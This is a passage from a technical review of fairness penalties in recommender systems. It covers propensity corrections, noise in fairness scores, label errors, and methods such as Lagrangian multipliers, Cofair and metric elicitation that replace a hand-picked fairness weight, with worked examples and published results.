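where the sum covers the held-out ratings and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that user i's rating of item j is among them. A cell with a squared error of e contributes e/Pᵢⱼ with probability Pᵢⱼ and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes e. The corrected error therefore equals the error over the whole matrix on average. In the table above it would average 0.85 for the plain model and 0.71 for the penalised one, which reverses the verdict. The same weights can go into the training loss, which corrects for missing ratings directly instead of through a fairness penalty.

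The method has several limits, and the first is that the correction makes the error estimate noisier. In the severe simulation, a test set of 10 per cent contains about 2,400 ratings that students gave to their own group's courses and only 120 that they gave to the other group's, yet the correction gives the two sets equal weight. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.020 without the correction and 0.047 with it. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by mn often reduces the noise but adds a small bias.

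The propensities are also usually unknown. If researchers have a small sample of ratings that users gave to randomly assigned items, they can estimate the propensities by comparing it with the ordinary ratings. Otherwise they have to predict them from what they know about users and items. Cho and colleagues estimated the share of ratings observed for each pairing of groups, and their figures show how little a correction by group would do on MovieLens:

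| Data | Men, male-preferred items | Men, female-preferred items | Women, male-preferred items | Women, female-preferred items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Last FM | 0.54% | 0.11% | 0.36% | 0.38% |

The largest weight would be only 1.4 times the smallest on MovieLens, compared with nearly five times on Last FM and 20 times in the simulation.

Corrections by group also miss individual choices. Suppose half of all women would give a film 5 stars and the other half would give it 2. If 20 per cent of the first half and 2 per cent of the second watch and rate it, the average recorded rating is 4.7, while the true average is 3.5. Giving every woman's rating the same weight leaves the average at 4.7. Correcting it would require knowing how the chance of rating a film depends on the rating itself, which can't be worked out from the recorded ratings alone.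 If some kind of rating is never recorded, no weight can correct for its absence.

Later methods, known as doubly robust, add a second model that predicts the error in every cell, and use the weighted ratings only to correct those predictions. The result is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, and it is usually less noisy when the predictions are good. But the propensities and predictions usually come from the same biased ratings, so both can be wrong at once. These methods all correct for missing ratings, so none of them fixes ratings that are present but misleadingly low because a group had unwelcoming experiences.

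### Noise in the fairness scores

Measures that compare errors item by item need many ratings of each item from each group. Dickens and colleagues tested on a fifth of about 450,000 MovieLens ratings of about 1,000 films, or about 90 ratings per film. If a quarter came from women, the averages for each film would be based on about 22 ratings from women and 67 from men. With a typical error of 0.945 stars, random variation alone would then give a value unfairness of about 0.18, even for a model that treated both groups identically. The number of ratings varies widely between films, which raises this figure.

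The plain model scored 0.349, so at least half of its measured unfairness may be due to chance. This may also explain why the value penalty hardly changed the score in either MovieLens study, since a penalty can't remove differences that come from which ratings happened to land in the test set.

The same reasoning casts doubt on some very low scores. In the simulation with the widest preference gap, Cho and colleagues' value penalty gave an RMSE of 0.34 but a value unfairness of only 0.0002. Their test set would have had about six ratings from each gender per course, so random errors with an RMSE of 0.34 would give a value unfairness of about 0.16. They therefore almost certainly calculated value unfairness on their training ratings. The low score shows that the penalty worked on those ratings, but it doesn't show that the model is equally accurate for women and men on new ones.

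When Lee and colleagues scored their penalised models on the reoffending data, the overall fairness scores were better on the test set than on the training set, but the average predictions for each combination of gender and ethnicity varied more with age. They attribute the greater variation to small groups. Only 71 people in the training set were over 65, and one combination of gender and ethnicity had five people of that age. Dickens and colleagues had a related problem with their version of the value penalty, which relies on estimates of each group's average rating of each film. They suspect that poor estimates explain why small coefficients did not reduce value unfairness.

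DEE doesn't have this problem, since it uses predictions for every cell and needs no ratings. But this also means a validation set adds nothing to the check on fairness, because the DEE compared across weights is the same quantity, apart from smoothing, that training minimised.

RMSE varies between runs too. On MovieLens, the DEE penalty raised the average RMSE by 0.010, and the standard deviations over five runs were 0.003 and 0.005. The increase is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real. Neighbouring weights in a sweep may differ by far less. Detecting a difference of 0.002 when runs vary by 0.004 would take about 32 independent runs per weight, or nearly eight hours for ten weights. Using the same splits and random starts at every weight and comparing paired results can considerably reduce the number of runs needed.

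The best of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the chosen weight is. If ten weights were equally good and single runs varied by 0.004, the best score would beat the true average by about 0.006 through luck. Averaging five runs per weight reduces this to about 0.003 but doesn't remove it, so the final model needs a test set that played no part in the choice.

### Missing and wrong group labels

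A fairness penalty requires group labels, at least during training. Random errors in these labels make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 10 per cent of the labels in each are wrong, a true gap of 0.5 stars between their average predictions is measured as 0.4. The penalty is then weaker than it would be with correct labels at the same weight, although closing the measured gap would still close the true one.

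Labelling mistakes that depend on taste are more harmful. Suppose a site guesses gender from viewing habits, and that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women like action films. If it labels everyone who likes action films a man and everyone else a woman, the gap between the labelled groups is 100 percentage points instead of 40. A penalty on that gap would push the model to treat people who like action films the same as people who don't, although a recommender is supposed to distinguish between them.

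Item labels can be missing as well. Cho and colleagues could find genre tags for only 5,706 of the 294,015 artists in Last FM, about 2 per cent, and left out the rest. Their fairness scores therefore cover only recommendations among tagged artists, who are probably better known than the others.

Labels can also be too coarse. Lee and colleagues tried a penalty that compared only Caucasian defendants with everyone else. It reduced the gap between those two groups, but left differences between women and men and among the other ethnic groups. A validation set with the same two labels would not have revealed those differences at any weight.

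## What can replace a hand-picked weight?

Researchers have proposed four ways to avoid picking λ by hand. Each asks people to set something else instead, and only two of the four have results on matrix factorisation:

| Approach | What people set instead of λ | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on unfairness, with a multiplier that adjusts during training | The largest acceptable unfairness | Classifiers and a language-model recommender |
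| Gradient methods that balance several objectives | A limit on the accuracy loss, or a rule for choosing among finished models | Matrix factorisation |
| One training run that gives several fairness levels | A level from 1 to 5 | Matrix factorisation and LightGCN |
| A weight inferred from people's choices | Answers to questions about which of two models is better | Classifiers, mostly with simulated judges |

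The matrix factorisation tests all used yes-or-no data, such as clicks, and trained the model to rank items, whereas Yao and Huang minimised squared error on star ratings.

### Stating a limit

Someone who knows how much unfairness is acceptable can put that number, ε, straight into the training problem. The task is then to find the lowest accuracy loss for which the fairness penalty is at most ε. To solve it, Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with the Lagrangian method, which uses the quantity

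L = accuracy loss + c × (fairness penalty − ε)

Training changes the model to lower L and changes c to raise it, but never lets c go below 0. If the penalty is above ε, c grows and fairness counts for more. If the penalty is below ε, c shrinks and accuracy counts for more. Each round has two steps:

1. Replace c with c + η × (fairness penalty − ε), or with 0 if that is negative. The number η is the multiplier's step size.
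2. Take an ordinary gradient step on L for the model, using the new c.

If η is 0, c never moves, and the method is the same as training with a fixed penalty coefficient.

The two-group case from earlier shows how this works. The model predicts 3 + d for one group and 3 − d for the other, the accuracy loss is (1 − d)², and the squared gap is 4d². Suppose the largest acceptable gap is one star, so ε is 1. Training starts from the plain model, with d = 1 and c = 0, and uses step sizes of 0.05 for c and 0.1 for d. The squared gap is 4, so c rises to 0.05 × (4 − 1) = 0.15. The slope of L is then −2(1 − d) + 8cd = 1.2, so d falls by 0.12 to 0.88. Further rounds give:

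| Round | c | d | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.880 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.725 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.477 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.454 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.497 | 0.99 |

The multiplier overshoots and then settles at 0.25. Finding this coefficient earlier required a formula for the whole trade-off curve, whereas here the only fairness decision was to limit the gap to one star.

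This could help with DEE in particular. The first step needs only the penalty's value, not its slope, so it can use the exact share of positive predictions while the second step uses the smoothed version. If the limit is set on the exact DEE, the smoothing that weakens Cho and colleagues' penalty would only make c settle at a larger number, without changing what the limit means.

### A target of 70 per cent

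Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification problem, with 400 points in two equal classes. They required a linear classifier to give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as fixed coefficients, then tried the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier. Some of the results were:

| Value | Probability, as coefficient | Accuracy, as coefficient | Probability, as step size | Accuracy, as step size |
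|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

No fixed coefficient came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. With the other five, which were the smallest, c grew too slowly to settle within 10,000 training steps.

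The result depends partly on the grid. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well include a coefficient that works. If the probability rises steadily between those two values, only a range of coefficients about 8 per cent wide would land within a point of the target. A grid from 0.0001 to 100 would need about 190 values to be sure of including one, but a search that halves the range each time would need about eight runs.

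In their second test, they trained a small neural network that had to leave at least half of its weights unused. A halving search over the coefficient took seven training runs, which agrees with the earlier estimate. The multiplier method added about 5 per cent to the time of each run in the first test and 2 per cent in the second. Its main practical advantage in such cases is that it can reach the target in one run instead of seven or eight.

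Setting a limit can also reach some models that no fixed coefficient can, but plain multiplier updates may not find them. In the cosine example, where every fixed coefficient gives one of the two extremes, these updates oscillated or got stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues then added damping, which makes c depend on the current violation as well as on the total of past ones, and found the right model at every limit they tried. The strength of the damping must also be chosen.

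Some versions also cap the multiplier. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020), for example, updates the multipliers after each pass through the data and keeps them below a preset maximum. If the limit requires a multiplier above that maximum, training can't meet the limit, and the cap acts as a fixed weight. In the 70 per cent test, a cap of 1 would have stopped the classifier at about 54 per cent.

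*Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) also uses multipliers, in this case to protect the worst-off group of items. It proves that this requirement is equivalent to reweighting the accuracy loss, with each group's interactions weighted by 1 − m, where m is that group's multiplier. A multiplier near 0 means that the requirement currently reduces accuracy only slightly.

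### Adjusting the penalty while the system runs

A multiplier can also adjust after training. Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, apply one to recommenders built on large language models, where they can't change the model itself. Their program builds each list one item at a time. At each place it picks the candidate with the highest value of

log-probability − c × disparity

Disparity measures how far the list's meaning is from items associated with similar users of the other gender. The program converts the texts to vectors to compare them, and takes the largest distance. A finished list counts as a violation if its disparity exceeds a fixed threshold. The program then adds η × (v − α) to c, where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and α is the target share of violations.

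Wu and He set both α and η to 0.05. Each violation therefore raises c by 0.0475, and any other list lowers c by 0.0025 unless c is already 0. The increases and decreases balance when one list in 20 is a violation.

Each update raises c by at least η × (v − α). Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

share of violations ≤ α + (final c − starting c)/(ηT)

If c rises by 2 over 1,000 lists, the share of lists that are violations is at most 0.05 + 2/50 = 0.09. Over 10,000 lists, the same rise gives a bound of 0.054. The bound is useful only if c stops growing, so Wu and He assume that above some value of c no list is a violation. This assumption fails if all of a user's candidate items are unacceptable, because the penalty can only affect which candidates are selected.

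A test on MovieLens with the language model Qwen3-8B measured how much the recommendations changed when only the user's stated gender changed. This score fell from 0.742 without any control to 0.474, and NDCG fell from 0.458 to 0.446. But the paper does not report the share of lists that counted as violations, so the test doesn't show whether the program met its 5 per cent target. The test also used supplied sets of candidates instead of items that the language model proposed.

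The same rule could work on top of a finished matrix factorisation, since it needs only a score for each candidate, but Wu and He did not try this. The rule also has its own settings. Raising the cut-off for counting users as similar from 0.80 to 0.95 lowered the gender score from 0.598 to 0.474 and NDCG from 0.454 to 0.446.

### Balancing the slopes at every step

Multi-objective gradient methods recompute the weights at each training step. The best-known one, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, looks for the weighted average of the two slopes that has the smallest length. If a is the slope of the accuracy loss and f the slope of the fairness penalty, the weight on accuracy is

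w = (f − a) · f / ‖a − f‖²

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. Suppose the model has two parameters, a is (2, 0) and f is (−1, 1). Then w = 4/10 = 0.4, and the average slope is (0.2, 0.6). A small step against it lowers both the loss and the penalty, at the same rate. A fixed λ of 0.2 would give a slope of (1.4, 0.2), and a step against that would raise the penalty.

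The method stops when no step improves both objectives, but this doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up. In the two-group case, the objectives' slopes have opposite signs for any d between 0 and 1, so some weighted average of them is zero and the method would never move. Every such model is already on the trade-off curve, and the starting point alone determines which one the method returns. In a real factorisation, both objectives can improve for a long time, but the end point still depends on where training began.

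Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, use this algorithm in Multi-FR, the method that took more than an hour on the small Epinions dataset in Togashi and colleagues' timings. They train five times and keep the model whose largest loss is smallest, a rule known as least misery. This choice depends on units. Applied to the accurate, middle and fair recommenders from earlier, it gives:

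| Penalty multiplied by | Largest loss, accurate | Largest loss, middle | Largest loss, fair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Accurate |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Middle |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 0.76 | Fair |

Multi-FR therefore removes the weight from training, but the scale of the penalty still affects which model is chosen. Wu and colleagues report large gains in fairness with almost no loss of accuracy on MovieLens and Last.fm data.

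### Protecting a level of accuracy

*Fairly Recommending with Social Attributes* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on the accuracy loss. It covers two kinds of fairness between groups of items, such as categories of video. Direct fairness means the groups get similar exposure. Social fairness also counts the followers of the people who see each item, because those people may pass it on.

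At each step, the SoFA method searches for a direction that lowers both kinds of unfairness. If the accuracy loss has risen above the limit, the direction must lower the loss too. Further conditions keep the balance between the two kinds within one of five regions, numbered from 0, which emphasises social fairness most, to 4, which emphasises direct fairness most.

Jin and colleagues started from a trained matrix factorisation and tested SoFA on clicks from KuaiRec, a video dataset, and on Epinions. Lower is better for the two unfairness scores:

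| Model | KuaiRec NDCG | Direct | Social | Epinions NDCG | Direct | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factorisation | 0.2426 | 0.0966 | 0.1119 | 0.0443 | 0.0252 | 0.0286 |
| Fixed penalty on direct unfairness | 0.2389 | 0.0062 | 0.0168 | 0.0450 | 0.0140 | 0.0196 |
| SoFA, region 0 | 0.2349 | 0.0296 | 0.0096 | 0.0364 | 0.0909 | 0.0294 |
| SoFA, region 2 | 0.2329 | 0.0103 | 0.0146 | 0.0451 | 0.0153 | 0.0210 |
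| SoFA, region 4 | 0.2402 | 0.0046 | 0.0227 | 0.0185 | 0.0095 | 0.0314 |

The accuracy limit helped on KuaiRec, where NDCG in region 4 was 0.2402 with it and 0.2193 without it. But on Epinions, NDCG in region 4 fell by 58 per cent even with the limit in place. The limit applies to the training loss, not to the quality of recommendation lists on new data, and the method reacts only after the loss has crossed the limit.

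A fixed penalty did nearly as well as SoFA. Jin and colleagues chose the penalty's coefficient from six values, and on Epinions the penalty matched the accuracy of SoFA's region 2 and was slightly fairer on both scores. SoFA's advantage is that it lets users choose among different balances between the two kinds of fairness.

The accuracy limit is also hard to choose. Jin and colleagues say it should be above the plain model's loss so that some fairer model can satisfy it, but they recommend setting it equal to that loss because limits 10 and 20 per cent higher gave lower NDCG on KuaiRec. If the plain model had already reached the lowest possible training loss, no other model could meet that limit. SoFA did become fairer, so either the plain model's loss was not the lowest possible or the final models exceeded the limit.

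### Training once and choosing the level later

Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, point out that different people may want different levels of fairness over time, and that retraining for each request is expensive. Their system, Cofair, trains five versions of every user's vector together. It has four parts:

- A shared layer turns the user's original vector into a summary that all five levels use.
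- Five small networks called adapters, one for each level, each produce a further vector from the original one.
- An output layer combines the summary with one adapter's vector to make the user vector for that level.
- An adversary tries to predict the user's gender from the result, as in the adversarial training described earlier.

After training, an operator picks a level, and the system uses the matching adapter. The training objective is the average over the five levels of

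ranking loss + cₜ × Fₜ

plus β times a user-level term. Here Fₜ is minus the adversary's prediction error at level t, so a lower value means that the vectors reveal less about gender. The user-level term adds ln(1 + e^x) for each user and each pair of neighbouring levels, where x is the rise in that user's F from one level to the next. It discourages the system from making anyone's vector more revealing at a stricter level. Chen and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but the term is only one part of the total, and a big enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

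Cofair sets the weights itself, starting from an initial value. The published rule simplifies to

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η × Fₜ₊₁/Fₜ

Both values of F are negative, so their ratio is positive and the weight rises at each level. Chen and colleagues write that the weight decreases when a level has not improved enough, which contradicts the formula. Anyone rebuilding the system should check their published code.

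In a test of Cofair's components, the five levels gave these results. The last column measures how differently the top-ten lists distribute items between women and men:

| Level | NDCG | Difference between women's and men's items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 | 0.2707 |
| 2 | 0.1996 | 0.2508 |
| 3 | 0.1980 | 0.2329 |
| 4 | 0.1987 | 0.2017 |
| 5 | 0.1913 | 0.1891 |

Moving from level 1 to level 4 cuts the difference by 25 per cent and NDCG by 1.4 per cent. Level 5 cuts the difference only slightly more and lowers NDCG by a further 3.7 per cent. When Chen and colleagues switched off the automatic weights, the difference was about 0.28 at all five levels, so the variation between levels comes from these weights.

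The levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of unfairness. A company that needs a difference below 0.20 can use level 5, but one that needs it below 0.15 has to retrain with a different value of η, β or the starting weight. Chen and colleagues tuned all three on validation data, so the method still requires a search for settings, but at an earlier stage.

The saving in time is also uneven. Multiplying the reported seconds per pass through the data by the number of passes gives these training times, in seconds:

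| Base model and data | Cofair | Fastest of four rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens 1M | 36 | 135 |
| Matrix factorisation, Last FM | 319 | 680 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens 1M | 83 | 141 |
| LightGCN, Last FM | 989 | 623 |

Cofair had the best trade-off curve in 15 of 16 comparisons with these methods. It came second in the other, on MovieLens with matrix factorisation, for one measure of accuracy. All four of the other methods also work by removing gender information from the user vectors. Chen and colleagues did not compare Cofair with a factorisation trained on a penalty such as DEE at several weights.

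### Inferring the weight from choices

If a person's judgement already implies a weight, it may be possible to recover it by asking questions. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a judge scores classifiers by

(1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of differences between groups

The judge never states λ, and only says which of two classifiers is better. The procedure has three stages:

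1. Show the judge pairs of classifiers with identical error rates for every group. The second term is then 0, so the answers reveal how bad the judge considers each kind of error.
2. Give some groups a classifier that puts everyone in the same class, and vary the error rates of the others. The direction of every difference is then known, and the answers reveal how much each difference matters.
3. Give every group but one random guesses, and search for λ. For each of two candidate values, work out which error rates for the remaining group would score highest, and ask the judge to compare the results. The judge's score has a single peak at the true λ, so the answers show which part of the range to discard.

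A recommender team that had already chosen squared error and DEE would need only something like the last stage. Suppose model X has a squared error of 0.73 and a DEE of 0.24, and model Y has 0.75 and 0.14. A judge who prefers Y accepts 0.02 more error for 0.10 less DEE, so c is above 0.2 and λ is above 0.17. If the judge also prefers Y to model Z, which has 0.78 and 0.09, then c is below 0.6 and λ is below 0.38, and further comparisons would narrow the range.

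The full procedure needs far more questions. With the published settings and base-2 logarithms in the formula, it needs about 550 for two classes and two groups, and about 6,000 for three of each. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on simulated judges with randomly generated hidden scores, and recovered those scores closely. The recovered scores also ranked 100 real classifiers on each of four datasets almost exactly as the judges did.

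*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes a preliminary study in which real people compared classifiers for cancer diagnosis. The study concerned the cost of errors in a two-class problem, not differences between groups. A later extension, *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025), adds other costs and rewards to the judge's score, and again tests the method only on synthetic data.

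The formula also assumes that the judge scores models by a weighted sum, and so would never prefer a model that no weight can select, such as the middle recommender. A judge might instead want the most accurate model with a DEE below 0.10. The procedure would give that judge a misleading λ, so stating a limit on DEE suits them better.

### Whose choice counts?

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. In the hiring questions, the options ran from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect. The preferred trade-off depended heavily on the setting, so a weight inferred for hiring would be a poor guide for film recommendations. Many participants also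 saw an unfair result as an inaccurate one, which doesn't fit a formula that treats accuracy and fairness as separate terms.

People also disagree within one setting. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants by which measures they valued in a job-matching system. Some groups had definite preferences among the fairness measures and others did not. Two of the groups without such preferences had opposite priorities for accuracy. If half the judges prefer a λ of 0.2 and the other half prefer 0.8, the average of 0.5 matches neither group's preference.

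Ramirez and colleagues object to a fixed weight mainly because it hides decisions to relax a fairness requirement. Once the requirement that a gap be zero becomes a penalty, it is no longer explicit in the objective. A developer can then relax it by lowering the coefficient, which looks like routine tuning, and can report accuracy without mentioning the gap. If the limit is stated instead, outsiders can check whether it is met, and changing it is a visible decision.

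Publication matters at least as much as the training method. A company could train a model with a fixed weight and publish its DEE, which anyone could compare with a legal limit, or it could train with a limit and keep that limit secret. A limit makes the decision easier to state and to argue about, but only if someone outside the company sees it. A limit also has every weakness of the measure it uses. DEE, for example, gives a perfect score to a system that recommends nothing.

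Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may describe the problem better than a hard limit when fairness is a preference to balance against other aims, with no clear threshold. For films, few people could say why a DEE of 0.05 is acceptable and 0.06 is not. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when it estimates the penalty from small samples. They reply that training with a fixed weight faces the same noise, and that fixing the weight moves the difficulty to choosing it. The multiplier is also a useful diagnostic, because one that never stops growing often means that the model cannot meet the limit.

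Their last counterargument is that a model can meet a limit on the training data and break it on new data, which is equally true of a penalty. In matrix factorisation, new ratings can make a model break a limit on value unfairness. DEE doesn't depend on ratings, so a finished model that meets a limit on the exact DEE will keep meeting it until the company retrains the model or adds users or items.
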